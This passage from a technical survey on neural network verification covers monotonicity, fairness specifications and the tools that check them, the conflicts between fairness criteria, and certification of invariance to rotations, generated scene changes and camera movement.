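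All five methods enforce monotonicity, so the table does not show how enforcing it affects accuracy. Sivaraman and colleagues measured this effect by comparing each network before and after correction. On the fuel-economy data, the mean squared error went from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on which inputs were constrained. Accuracy on the heart-disease data stayed at 85%. When they also added counterexamples to the training data, the error on house prices fell from 14.37 to 11.07 for the network that had to be monotonic in the crime rate. A correct monotonicity rule can therefore improve a network by preventing it from fitting noise.

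### Bounds from two corners

Monotonicity also makes other specifications easier to verify, because a monotonic function reaches its minimum and maximum at opposite corners of a box of inputs. So one calculation, for the least favourable applicant, was enough to prove the bank's rule.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) extends this to functions that are not monotonic by building a network as the difference of two increasing functions. The loan network's score difference, i − (d + 0.1g), has this form. The lower bound is the first function's minimum minus the second's maximum, and the upper bound is the first's maximum minus the second's minimum. For the loan network, this gives the same range as interval bound propagation.

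Computing each pair of bounds takes two runs of the network. On an eight-layer network with one input, this was about 20,600 times as fast as α-CROWN, a standard bounding method, and gave a range 5.1% wider. The method requires a restricted architecture, but prediction quality (R², where 1 is perfect) differed from that of ordinary networks by at most 0.011 on average. The tests covered only small regression problems. The bounds are also not always tight. For f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| between 0 and 2, the true range is 0 to 1, but one way of splitting f into two increasing functions gives −2 to 2 and another gives −1 to 1. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore train the network to keep its bounds narrow.

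In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) apply the same principle to systems that change over time, such as road networks in which more traffic now never means less traffic later. They train a monotonic network as a safety certificate, a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Since both the system and the certificate preserve order, checking a finite number of boundary points is enough. This worked for a model with 13,659 state variables. The method assumes the system is monotonic, which an engineer must justify separately.

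### Databases, video and aircraft parts

Two benchmarks in the annual verification contest include monotonicity. One covers networks that perform tasks inside computer systems. Four of these networks estimate cardinality, the number of rows a database query will return, which helps the database plan its work. If one query asks for customers under 30 and another for customers under 40, the second cannot return fewer rows. This order is unusually well founded because it follows from logic rather than an expert's judgement.

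These properties were already part of *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). The benchmark has since gained networks that choose the bitrate, and so the quality, of streamed video, and Ladner and colleagues (2026) list five of them. These networks must also produce a larger output for a larger input. In a video player, this could mean that a faster connection never leads to a lower bitrate.

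The other is the Collins Aerospace benchmark on the useful life of aircraft parts, whose networks take 400 to 800 sensor values. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the benchmark's monotonicity properties are local. A script picks a test input at random and shifts readings by 5% to 20% in one direction, and the estimate must move in the expected direction. A proof does not cover pairs of inputs far from the chosen one.

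*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) also checks local monotonicity for a network that estimates a turbine's remaining life, but not for one that estimates a battery's charge. This makes sense because a battery can be recharged, whereas a turbine normally only wears out.

### Images

Monotonicity rarely suits perception because the natural order on pixels has no useful meaning. One image ranks above another if every pixel is at least as bright. If the score for "pedestrian" had to rise with brightness, a completely white image would get the highest score. Reversing the order would give the highest score to a completely black image.

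A network that takes an image and other data as input can still be monotonic in the other data. Liu and colleagues trained one to detect chest disease from an X-ray and four other inputs. They required that the predicted probability never fall as the patient's age or number of follow-up examinations rose, but did not require monotonicity in the X-ray.

An order can also apply to the scene instead of the pixels. If R(s) is the image of a scene s, the requirement becomes:

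for all scenes s, s′: if s ⪯ s′, then f(R(s)) ≤ f(R(s′))

For example, if an obstacle moves farther away and nothing else changes, a network that estimates its distance should not give a smaller number. In one contest benchmark, a network generates a road image from a distance and four other numbers, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The benchmark only limits the error of the estimate, but a verifier could also check monotonicity by comparing two copies of the combined network, with different distances and the same four other numbers. A proof would cover only images that the generator can produce.

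Damage can be ordered similarly, since a photograph of a longer crack should not lead to a lower estimate of wear. Occlusion is less clear, because hiding more of a pedestrian should usually lower a detector's confidence, but the object in front may itself be evidence of a pedestrian, such as a pram they are pushing. "All else equal" is then hard to define, because adding the pram changes both how much of the pedestrian is visible and what else is in the picture.

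## Fairness

A fairness specification limits how much a person's group, such as sex, race or age bracket, may influence a decision. The input that records the group is called the protected attribute, and in the loan network it is g. At income 0.55 and debt 0.5, the network approves an applicant from group 0, whose score difference is 0.05, and refuses one from group 1, whose difference is −0.05. Researchers define this kind of unfairness with several different formulas, and the same network can be fair under one and unfair under another.

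### Comparing individuals

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced individual fairness in 2012 as the requirement that similar people get similar treatment. In their version, a decision-maker M assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and

for all x, x′: D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, and D measures how much their probabilities differ. This is a Lipschitz bound that requires someone to choose a distance.

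Most verification research uses a simpler rule, which Boetius and Leue call dependency fairness. It compares people who differ only in the protected attribute. If x stands for all the other inputs, the rule is:

for all x and all values a, a′ of g: class(f(x, a)) = class(f(x, a′))

The loan network breaks this rule for every applicant whose income exceeds their debt by no more than 0.1.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) adds two variants. Targeted fairness applies the rule to part of the population, such as people in sales who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week. ε-fairness also lets the other attributes differ slightly, so two people from different groups must get the same decision even if their ages are five years apart.

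The second variant has the same problem as the obvious definition of global robustness. Two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and if they belong to different groups, they count as a violation even if the bank has removed g from the network. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing probabilities, which can change gradually.

### Comparing groups

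Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(approve | g = 1) = P(approve | g = 0)

Suppose every applicant has a debt of 0.5 and incomes in both groups are uniform between 0 and 1. The network approves applicants in group 0 with incomes above 0.5 and applicants in group 1 with incomes above 0.6, so the approval rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The rates differ by 0.1 and their ratio is 0.8. Verifiers usually check that the ratio is at least some threshold, commonly 0.8, which comes from US guidance on hiring.

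Equalised odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, takes the right decision y into account:

P(approve | y, g = 1) = P(approve | y, g = 0) for each value of y

If the applicants who would repay are exactly those with incomes above 0.5, the network approves all of them in group 0 but only 80% of them in group 1, so it violates equalised odds. But if members of group 1 need an income above 0.6 to repay, the network makes no mistakes and satisfies equalised odds, though it still violates demographic parity and dependency fairness.

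A network can also satisfy demographic parity while treating individuals arbitrarily. If it approved applicants in group 0 with incomes above 0.5 and applicants in group 1 with incomes below 0.5, both approval rates would be 0.5, but almost every applicant would get the opposite decision if they were in the other group.

### Comparing a person with a counterfactual

Matt Kusner and colleagues defined counterfactual fairness in 2017. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Unlike dependency fairness, this takes into account what else would have been different. For a person with inputs x and group a, the formula is

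P(Y(g←a′) = y | x, a) = P(Y(g←a) = y | x, a) for every decision y and every group a′

where Y(g←a′) is the decision after setting the group to a′ and letting the consequences follow. Working out the consequences requires a causal model.

Suppose employers underpay group 1, so that income is i = u − 0.1g, where u is what the person would earn in group 0. A network that ignores g and approves a loan whenever i > d satisfies dependency fairness. But it is not counterfactually fair, because it refuses a member of group 1 with income 0.45 and debt 0.5, who would have earned 0.55 in group 0 and got the loan. A network that approves whenever i + 0.1g > d is counterfactually fair, because i + 0.1g equals u. It violates dependency fairness, because it uses g to correct for the underpayment.

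With a causal model this simple, a verifier can check the property by comparing two runs. It varies u and d, gives one copy of the network the income u with g = 0, and gives the other u − 0.1 with g = 1. Justifying the causal model is harder, because data on incomes and groups may fit several models equally well, and each can imply a different counterfactual income for the same person.

### Searching for unfair pairs

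Dependency fairness needs two copies of the network, joined by self-composition. In VNN-LIB 2.0, with the two copies declared as before, the query for the loan network is:

```
; same income, same debt, different group
(assert (== A[0] B[0]))
(assert (== A[1] B[1]))
(assert (== A[2] 0.0))
(assert (== B[2] 1.0))

; violation: one applicant gets the loan, the other does not
(assert (or (and (> P[0] P[1]) (<= Q[0] Q[1]))
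            (and (<= P[0] P[1]) (> Q[0] Q[1]))))
```

The answer is "sat", for example with income 0.55 and debt 0.5.

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, avoid the second copy. Their tool, Libra, divides the input space into boxes but never splits the protected attribute, so a box that contains a person also contains the same person with every other value of that attribute. If the network can make only one decision within a box, it is fair there. Otherwise, Libra works backwards from each decision to the inputs that lead to it, then drops the protected attribute from those inputs. If the sets for different decisions overlap, some people get different decisions depending on their group. For the loan network with debt 0.5, approval is possible at incomes above 0.5 and refusal at incomes up to 0.6, so the sets overlap between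 0.5 and 0.6.

The backward step is exact but slow, because each ReLU that may be on or off can double the number of cases. On US census data, Libra analysed 99.9% of the input space for a network with 20 hidden neurons, 61% for one with 80 and 24% for one with 320. With 1,280 neurons, it reached its 13-hour time limit. The size of the region mattered more than the size of the network. When Urban and colleagues restricted the analysis to a narrow group of people, Libra analysed over 99.9% of that region even for the largest network.

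Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, gives both copies of the network to a general constraint solver. Biswas and Rajan tested it on 25 networks from earlier research and from the model-sharing website Kaggle. The solver alone settled only one of them, given 30 hours per network. Fairify therefore divides the inputs into regions and removes neurons that are always off within a region. Given half an hour per network, it found violations in 19 of the 25, and a longer run on the other six found violations in three more. It did not prove any of the networks fair.

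A plain "unfair" says little about how widespread the problem is. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, therefore compute the share of the input domain on which the network is provably fair. Their method bounds the output separately for each group and splits the domain where the bounds are inconclusive. For the loan network with debt 0.5, it would work as follows:

1. Over all incomes, either group could get either decision, so the method splits the range at 0.5.
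2. Below 0.5, the network refuses both groups. This half is fair.
3. Between 0.75 and 1, it approves both groups, which raises the certified share to 75%.
4. Further splits raise the share towards 90%. What remains is the band between 0.5 and 0.6, where the decision depends on the group.

Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks, including the 25 from Fairify, and found counterexamples in all of them. The table compares the certified shares for five of the networks.

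| Data and protected attribute | Hidden neurons | Fairify | FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 32 | 77.25% in 23 minutes | 96.27% in 1 second |
| German credit, age | 9 | 2.98% in 8 minutes | 58.44% in 7 seconds |
| US census, gender | 128 | 0% in 33 minutes | 19.12% in 4 minutes |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 24 | 80.00% in 17 minutes | 97.27% in 0.01 seconds |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 10,000 | Out of memory | 97.59% in 101 seconds |

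The COMPAS networks are easy to verify despite their size because they have only six inputs. A low share does not prove that unfairness is widespread, because the method stops splitting a small region once it finds a counterexample there and counts the whole region as undecided.

A network can have a high share of inputs certified as fair because it gives nearly everyone the same answer. Of the five German credit networks, the two with certified shares above 99% have accuracies of 69% and 71%. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so a network that classified everyone as a good risk would be about 70% accurate and perfectly fair. The other three networks are more accurate, at 73% to 75%, but FairQuant certified only 33% to 58% of their inputs.

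These percentages give every combination of inputs the same weight. The German credit data describe 1,000 people, but the input domain contains over 435 trillion combinations. One of Fairify's counterexamples is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. A regulator would care more about a violation that affects ordinary applicants. Urban et al. and Kim et al. both point out that their percentages could be weighted by a realistic distribution.

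### Training for individual fairness

Ordinary training evidently does not produce dependency fairness, so some researchers build it into training. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) uses the doubled network to compute an upper bound on how much the output can differ between two similar people anywhere in the domain, and adds this bound as a penalty during training. It then divides the domain by the values of its categorical inputs, such as occupation, and counts the parts in which a complete verifier finds no violation.

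| Data | Accuracy before and after | Share of positive decisions | Certified parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 84.6% → 82.3% | 20.8% → 18.1% | 1.8% → 97.9% |
| German credit | 75.3% → 72.7% | 79.0% → 83.1% | 14.8% → 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% → 65.1% | 61.6% → 66.0% | 47.2% → 100% |
| Law school | 87.6% → 84.9% | 21.4% → 17.5% | 34.2% → 70.1% |

The third column helps identify networks that become fair by giving almost everyone the same answer. This may have begun to happen on the law school data when Khedr and Shoukry also allowed numerical inputs to differ slightly, as in ε-fairness. The share of positive decisions fell from 21.5% to 9.1%, and accuracy fell by almost eight percentage points.

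Another experiment tested whether fairness near the training data implies fairness elsewhere. For one version of the property on the census data, the verifier found no violation around any training example, but when the whole domain was divided into parts, it could certify only 57% of them.

*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) starts with a fair network and keeps it fair during training. Zhang and Sun give the initial weights tiny random values and check the network with a verifier such as Fairify. This is much easier than verifying an accurate network. Training then uses randomised response, a survey technique that hides sensitive answers by randomly altering some of them. Zhang and Sun prove that the training updates preserve dependency fairness, so the finished network needs no verification.

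### Measuring approval rates

To check demographic parity, a verifier has to measure what fraction of each group the network approves. This requires a population model, a probability distribution over applicants. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) framed fairness as a verification problem relative to such a model. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presented FairSquare, a tool for this problem.

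FairSquare combines the population model and the decision program into one formula, whose solutions might be all the approved applicants from group 1. It fills this region with boxes that do not overlap. The probability of a box is easy to compute, so the boxes found so far give a lower bound on the approval rate, and boxes of refused applicants give an upper bound. For group 1 in the running example, splitting the income range in half repeatedly gives these bounds:

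1. The network refuses everyone below 0.5 and approves everyone above 0.75. The approval rate is between 0.25 and 0.5.
2. It also approves everyone between 0.625 and 0.75, which raises the lower bound to 0.375.
3. It refuses everyone between 0.5 and 0.5625, which reduces the upper bound to 0.4375.

Since the rate for group 0 is 0.5, the ratio lies between 0.75 and 0.875. These bounds prove a requirement of 0.7 and refute one of 0.9. A requirement of exactly 0.8 would keep the verifier running forever, because halving the range never produces a boundary at exactly 0.6. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) excludes such ties from its proof that its own method is complete, and suggests tightening the requirement slightly.

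Albarghouthi and colleagues tested the verifier FairSquare on 13 programs that predict whether a person has a high income, each with three population models. They required the rate of high-income predictions for women to be more than 0.85 times the rate for men. FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems within its time limits, proving the program fair in 21 and unfair in 11. Only three of the programs were neural networks. FairSquare failed on the largest, which had three inputs and two hidden neurons, under all three population models.

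Under a population model that treated all attributes as independent, every program that FairSquare could settle was fair, but FairSquare proved several of the same programs unfair when the model included correlations between attributes. A proof of group fairness is therefore only as reliable as the population model it assumes, much as a proof of counterfactual fairness depends on the causal model.

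Sampling is an alternative that needs less computation. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents VeriFair, which draws random applicants from the population model until it can answer with a small, chosen probability of error. FairSquare's guarantee is stronger because it never answers incorrectly, but sampling can handle far larger networks.

Boetius and colleagues keep this certainty but verify faster by using the bounding methods of ordinary verifiers. On FairSquare's benchmark, their tool solved four more problems than FairSquare within 15 minutes. On the problems both tools solved, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. They also built a harder benchmark from US census data, which tests whether an income predictor satisfies demographic parity between the sexes. For a network with ten hidden neurons, their tool needed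 less than half an hour for up to seven input variables, but more than an hour for eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values.

With four inputs, the method was barely slower even on networks with 10,000 neurons. This may not hold for other tasks, because the bigger networks were no more accurate than the small ones and may have had equally simple decision boundaries. In general, the problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a set of constraints, whereas finding an unfair pair requires only one solution.

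### When fair rules contradict each other

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, then proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when the groups have different base rates, apart from a few exceptional cases.

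The argument takes a few lines of arithmetic. For each group of loan applicants, let

- p be the share who would repay (the base rate)
- v be the share of approved applicants who repay
- t be the share of repayers whom the network approves
- e be the share of non-repayers whom it approves

Approved repayers make up tp of the group, and approved non-repayers make up e(1 − p). The ratio of the second to the first must equal (1 − v)/v, so

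e = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

When a network decides who gets a loan, some fairness specifications can conflict. If two groups differ in the share of applicants who would repay, but the network approves the same share of repayers in each group and the same share of approved applicants repay, then it must approve different shares of the applicants who would default. The only exceptions are when every approved applicant repays or when no repayer gets a loan.

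In an example with 100 loan applicants from each group, 50 applicants in group 0 and 40 in group 1 would repay. In both groups, the network approves 80% of the applicants who would repay (t), and 80% of the applicants it approves would repay (v). In group 0, it approves 40 repayers and 10 of the 50 non-repayers, so the false positive rate (e) is 20%. In group 1, it approves 32 repayers and 8 of the 60 non-repayers, so e is 13.3%. The network could equalise e only by making v or t differ between the groups.

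Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions like these, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar one for risk scores. Calibration requires, for example, that about 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. If scores are calibrated but predictions are imperfect and the groups have different base rates, the groups' average scores cannot match both among people who turn out positive and among those who turn out negative.

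As a result, some sets of specifications are almost impossible to satisfy together. If the base rates differ and a bank demands equal v, t and e, the verifier will refute the specification for every network that approves both some people who would repay and some who would not. Retraining can produce a useful network that passes only if the network no longer approves anyone who would not repay, which is rarely realistic. Tolerances can remove the contradiction. If the bank accepts differences of up to 10 percentage points, the network in the example passes because its values of e differ by less than seven points.

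If a bank's loan model cannot meet every fairness criterion at once, the bank has to decide which errors matter most. Equal true positive rates protect applicants who would repay, while equal positive predictive values ensure that an approval carries the same risk in both groups. Both criteria require reliable data on who would repay, which the bank doesn't have for applicants it refused. Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, needs no such data, but even a perfect predictor violates it if the groups' repayment rates really differ.

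### Proxies for the protected attribute

The easiest way to satisfy dependency fairness is to withhold the protected attribute from the network. Boetius and colleagues consider the rule insufficient because other inputs can still reveal the group. Suppose the loan network no longer receives g, and that incomes are uniform between 0 and 0.8 in group 1. With debt at 0.5, the approval rates are 50% and 37.5%. The ratio is 0.75, below the usual threshold, although the network satisfies dependency fairness.

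FairSquare found several decision trees unfair to women under the population models with correlations, although none of the trees it analysed used a person's sex. Albarghouthi and colleagues also give a made-up example of a hiring program that uses only experience and the rank of an applicant's college. The program was unfair to a minority whose members tended to attend lower-ranked colleges. Giving experience five times the weight made it provably fair under the same population model.

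Urban and colleagues respond that a verifier can treat a suspected proxy as the protected attribute. It could check, for instance, whether changing only the postcode ever changes a credit decision. This works for identified proxies, but a network can also infer a person's group from a combination of inputs that individually reveal little about it. Checking demographic parity detects such cases without a list of proxies, if the population model includes the relevant correlations.

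They also argue that a network sometimes needs the protected attribute. For example, a lender might be allowed to consider age only above a certain threshold. Boetius and colleagues reply that the system can replace the attribute with a fixed value wherever it should not matter. A developer who can change the inputs therefore has a simpler way to get the same guarantee, so verifying dependency fairness seems most useful for auditors, who have to assess a network as it is.

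### Who counts as similar

Dwork and colleagues' formula does not specify the distance d, and choosing it is a moral decision. The formula cannot determine, for example, whether two applicants with equal incomes are similar if one supports three children. Critics can object that the specification already requires an answer to the question it was supposed to settle. Dwork and colleagues accept that the distance has to come from outside the mathematics, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and want it to be open to public debate.

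Dependency fairness makes an extreme choice about which people must be treated alike. It requires nothing for two people whose incomes differ by a cent, unless income is protected, and someone still has to decide which attributes to protect. Urban and colleagues show the effect of that decision on networks trained to predict reoffending. When they declared the number of previous offences a protected attribute, Libra reported bias among white defendants, covering 18% to 25% of the inputs it analysed. They consider this bias intended, since a criminal record is a reason to expect further offences. When they applied the same formula to race among people under 25, Libra detected the bias they had deliberately added to the training data.

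Writing the judgement as a formula gives critics something definite to dispute, though it does not make the judgement correct. For example, a bank that uses d to declare a five-year age difference irrelevant has made a commitment that outsiders can check.

### Language models and faces

For text, changing the group can be as simple as replacing "he" with "she", but a verifier cannot cover every possible prompt to a large language model. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Isha Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses sampling. The method generates sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, adds random text in front, and uses another program to judge whether the answers are biased. This gives a range that contains the probability of an unbiased answer with high confidence. Like VeriFair's guarantee, it applies only to the distribution the prompts were sampled from.

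A photograph of a face has no input like g. A person's sex or skin colour affects thousands of pixels, which also depend on the lighting, the camera and the person's hair. One substitute is a generative model G that turns a short list of numbers z into a face. If moving z in a direction v makes faces look older, say, the requirement becomes:

for all z and all t between −τ and τ: class(f(G(z))) = class(f(G(z + tv)))

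In 2022 Momchil Peychev and colleagues used this idea to train image classifiers and certify them around individual photographs. The guarantees hold with high probability.

The direction v usually comes from labelled photographs, so it includes whatever tends to accompany the label. A direction for "female" may add make-up and longer hair, so a classifier whose answer changes may have reacted to the make-up. The labels also reflect what annotators think members of a group look like, and may not match how the people in the photographs identify themselves.

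Error rates can be compared between groups without altering any faces. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that infer gender from photographs. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These rates were measured on one collection of photographs. A proof about all faces would require a population model for images, which is harder to write down than a distribution of incomes.

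## Invariance to meaningful changes of the input

A small change in what an image shows can change its pixels a lot. For example, a row of pixels that crosses a sharp edge might have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the edge moves by one pixel, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, and the third pixel has changed by 1.0, its full range. Robustness benchmarks often limit each pixel's change, ε, to 1/255, or about 0.004, so their proofs do not cover the shifted image. Raising ε to 1.0 would include it, but would also include every other possible image, so a classifier could pass only by giving them all the same label.

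A specification of semantic invariance describes the permitted changes by their meaning instead, such as rotation, fog, a different camera position or a rewording.

### Equivalent inputs and similar scenes

Seshia and colleagues give two definitions. The first divides the inputs into equivalence classes X₁, X₂, … and requires the same output throughout each class:

for every class Xᵢ and all x, x′ ∈ Xᵢ: f(x) = f(x′)

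Requiring invariance for every input suits changes that never affect the right answer, such as mirroring a photograph of a cat, but not changes that preserve the right answer only when they are small, such as rotating a handwritten digit. If rotating any image by one degree never changes its class, then 180 such rotations don't change it either, so a 6 must be in the same class as a 9.

The second definition, semantic robustness, starts from a description s of a scene, which might list the positions of the cars and pedestrians around a vehicle. A rendering function R turns this description into the image R(s) that the network receives. Similar scenes must then get similar outputs:

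for all s, s′: if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

Unlike equivalence, similarity is not transitive, so two scenes can both resemble a third without resembling each other. But if "similar outputs" means "the same class", no useful classifier satisfies the definition, just as none satisfies the obvious definition of global robustness. Seshia and colleagues leave both kinds of similarity undefined because they think researchers still have much to learn about describing and rendering scenes.

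In practice, researchers mostly start from one image with a known label y. They write its changed versions as g(κ), where κ is a short list of parameters, such as an angle, and K is the permitted range:

for all κ ∈ K: class(f(g(κ))) = y

Like local robustness, this is a trace property, and any verifier that can bound the function g can handle it. The main difficulty is finding a g that produces the same images as the real change.

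### Brightness, rotation and other changes with a formula

Brightness and contrast are the easiest case. A pixel with value p becomes αp + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Since p is fixed for a given image, the result is linear in α and β. A developer can therefore add a layer in front of the network to compute every pixel from α and β, and the verifier only has to vary those two numbers. A blur that mixes each pixel with the average of its neighbours works the same way, because the result is linear in the mixing proportion.

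Because all pixels share these parameters, the query covers only images that the transformation can produce. Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.8 and 0.3, and a classifier outputs "edge" if the first exceeds the second by more than 0.2. Changing the brightness by up to ±0.2 shifts both pixels equally, so their difference stays at 0.5 and the output doesn't change. If the query instead gives each pixel its own range of ±0.2, the verifier can return the counterexample 0.6 and 0.5, where the first pixel is darker and the second is brighter. No change in the image's brightness can produce that.

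Rotation is harder. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, compute each pixel of the rotated image by rotating its position back to find where it came from in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so its value is a weighted average of the four surrounding ones. Contrast and brightness can then be adjusted. Scaling, shearing (slanting the picture) and translation (moving it sideways or up and down) use the same method with a different formula for the position.

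The resulting pixel value is a curved function of the angle. Earlier methods bounded each operation separately and lost precision at every step. The tool of Balunović and colleagues, DeepG, bounds the whole calculation at once by enclosing each pixel's value between two straight lines. Their example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit as the angle φ goes from 0 to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians:

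1. DeepG samples some angles. At φ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. It finds the line that never lies above these points and is as close to them as possible on average. This is 1.07 − 0.90φ. The line may still be too high at other angles. At 45 degrees it gives 0.36, but the pixel's value is only about 0.30.
3. It bounds the largest such error. To do this, it splits the range of angles into pieces, computes the error in the middle of each piece, and adds the most by which the error could grow towards the piece's ends. In the example, the bound comes to 0.10.
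4. It lowers the line by that amount. The new line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, lies below the pixel's true value at every angle in the range.

A second line bounds the value from above. Because the lines for all pixels depend on the same φ, the verifier can account for the pixels changing together.

### Certified rotations

DeepG is precise but slow. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present a faster version called Super-DeepG. They prove that the best line in step 2 must touch at least one sampled point, because otherwise it could be raised slightly. Super-DeepG therefore computes the best line through each sample and keeps the best of these, so it needs no general optimisation solver. In step 3, it checks a fixed grid of pieces instead of refining them one after another. A graphics processor can do both steps for all pixels at once.

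On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, both tools certified 65% of the images. DeepG took about 2,390 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds, or 1.9 seconds with fewer samples. Some of this speedup comes from hardware, because DeepG cannot use a graphics processor. The table shows Super-DeepG's results on the first 100 test images of each collection. With so few images, the percentages could be off by several points.

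| Images | Rotation | Correct without rotation | Certified for every angle | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 98% | 98% | 0.4 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 74% | 65% | 1.9 seconds |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | Not reported | 18% | 3.7 seconds |

The TinyImageNet network has 3.6 million parameters and had no special training to withstand rotation. On MNIST, the tool certified every image that the network classified correctly.

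*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls this problem intrinsically much harder than ordinary robustness because the pixels vary so nonlinearly. But rotation varies only one number, the angle, so a verifier can split a range of angles into hundreds of pieces and check each one. It cannot do the same with 3,072 separate pixel ranges. For Super-DeepG, cutting the MNIST range into one-degree pieces instead of six-degree pieces raised the certified share from 86% to 98%. The 2024 method bounds each pixel more tightly, using several straight segments, and reached 91% with six-degree pieces. Its published time was 28 seconds per image, and Super-DeepG's simpler bounds with more pieces were both faster and more precise.

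Splitting can also make up for crude bounds, within limits. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier that was 60 to 42,600 times as fast as earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. They also verified a network for autonomous driving, the first result of this kind. Their verifier uses simple intervals and relies on very small pieces. When Cohen and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 network trained for it, it certified 63% of the images by cutting 20 degrees into 100,000 pieces, taking about one second per image. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, which had no such training, it certified at most 23%, even with ten million pieces.

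The advantage of having few parameters shrinks when several changes are combined. Moving a picture horizontally and vertically takes two parameters, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 pieces to cover shifts of up to one pixel in each direction. If rotation and scaling each needed ten pieces as well, the total would be 10,000. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) addresses combinations of shifts, rotation and scaling with a tool called GeoRobust, and uses it to compare popular classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

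All these formulas rotate or shift a flat picture, which only approximates what happens when a camera moves. Cohen and colleagues' formula treats everything outside the original picture as zero, so a rotated photograph gets black corners where a real camera would record more of the scene. A sideways shift moves near and distant objects by the same amount, but when a real camera moves sideways, near objects move further across the picture. Other changes, such as fog, have no simple formula that works from the picture alone, because the effect depends on how far away each object is.

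### A generator in front of the classifier

When nobody can write down a formula for a change, a network can learn the change from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proceed as follows:

1. They collect pairs of images in which one is a changed version of the other, for example the same room under two kinds of lighting.
2. They train a generator g, which takes the original image x and a list of numbers z, the latent vector, and reproduces the changed version. Different values of z produce different changes.
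3. They define the permitted images as everything the generator produces from x when z stays within a distance ε of zero:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

This set resembles the input set in local robustness, but it limits the distance in z instead of in pixels, so a small change in z can alter the whole image. Wong and Kolter learned such sets for common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for changes in the lighting of real rooms, and used them to train more robust networks.

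For verification, one joins the generator and the classifier into a single network and lets only z vary. The precondition is a range for each latent number. A contest benchmark on "distribution shifts" does this for slanted handwritten digits. Its combined network takes the 784 pixels of the original image, which the query fixes, and eight latent numbers, which vary around values that represent a typical slant for that image. The networks have between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, six verifiers solved all 72 instances, proving 64 and refuting eight.

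A slant also has an exact formula, so this benchmark demonstrates the method on a change that does not need it. The same construction would work for fog or snow, given suitable pairs of images. But the verifier has to bound the generator as well as the classifier, and realistic images generally require large generators.

The largest networks of this type in the contest are in the benchmark with generated road images. One network generates an image from five numbers, including the requested distance to a car, and another estimates that distance from the image. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and the images measure 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. In the query, the five inputs can vary within small ranges, and the estimate must stay within a slightly larger range around the requested distance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight of the 21 instances and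 refuted 12.

A refutation here does not show which network is wrong. If the generator was asked for a car at 20 metres and the second network estimates 25, the second network may have misjudged the picture, or the generator may have drawn the car too far away. A proof could also succeed even if both networks are wrong, because the developers trained them together and both could associate the same wrong picture with 20 metres. The same doubts apply when researchers verify a complete control system using such a generator in place of a camera.

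### Camera movement

A rendering function can also come from a three-dimensional model of a place, such as the dense point clouds of indoor scenes in the MetaRoom benchmark. A program projects the points onto the virtual camera's image plane and keeps the nearest point for each pixel. Moving the virtual camera changes the image much as moving a real one would, with near objects shifting more than distant ones.

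The networks recognise 20 kinds of object in 32 × 56 pixel images and have between 466,000 and 7.4 million parameters. The camera moves along one axis or rotates around another. In 2026, three verifiers solved 99 of the 100 instances, proving 93 and finding counterexamples to six.

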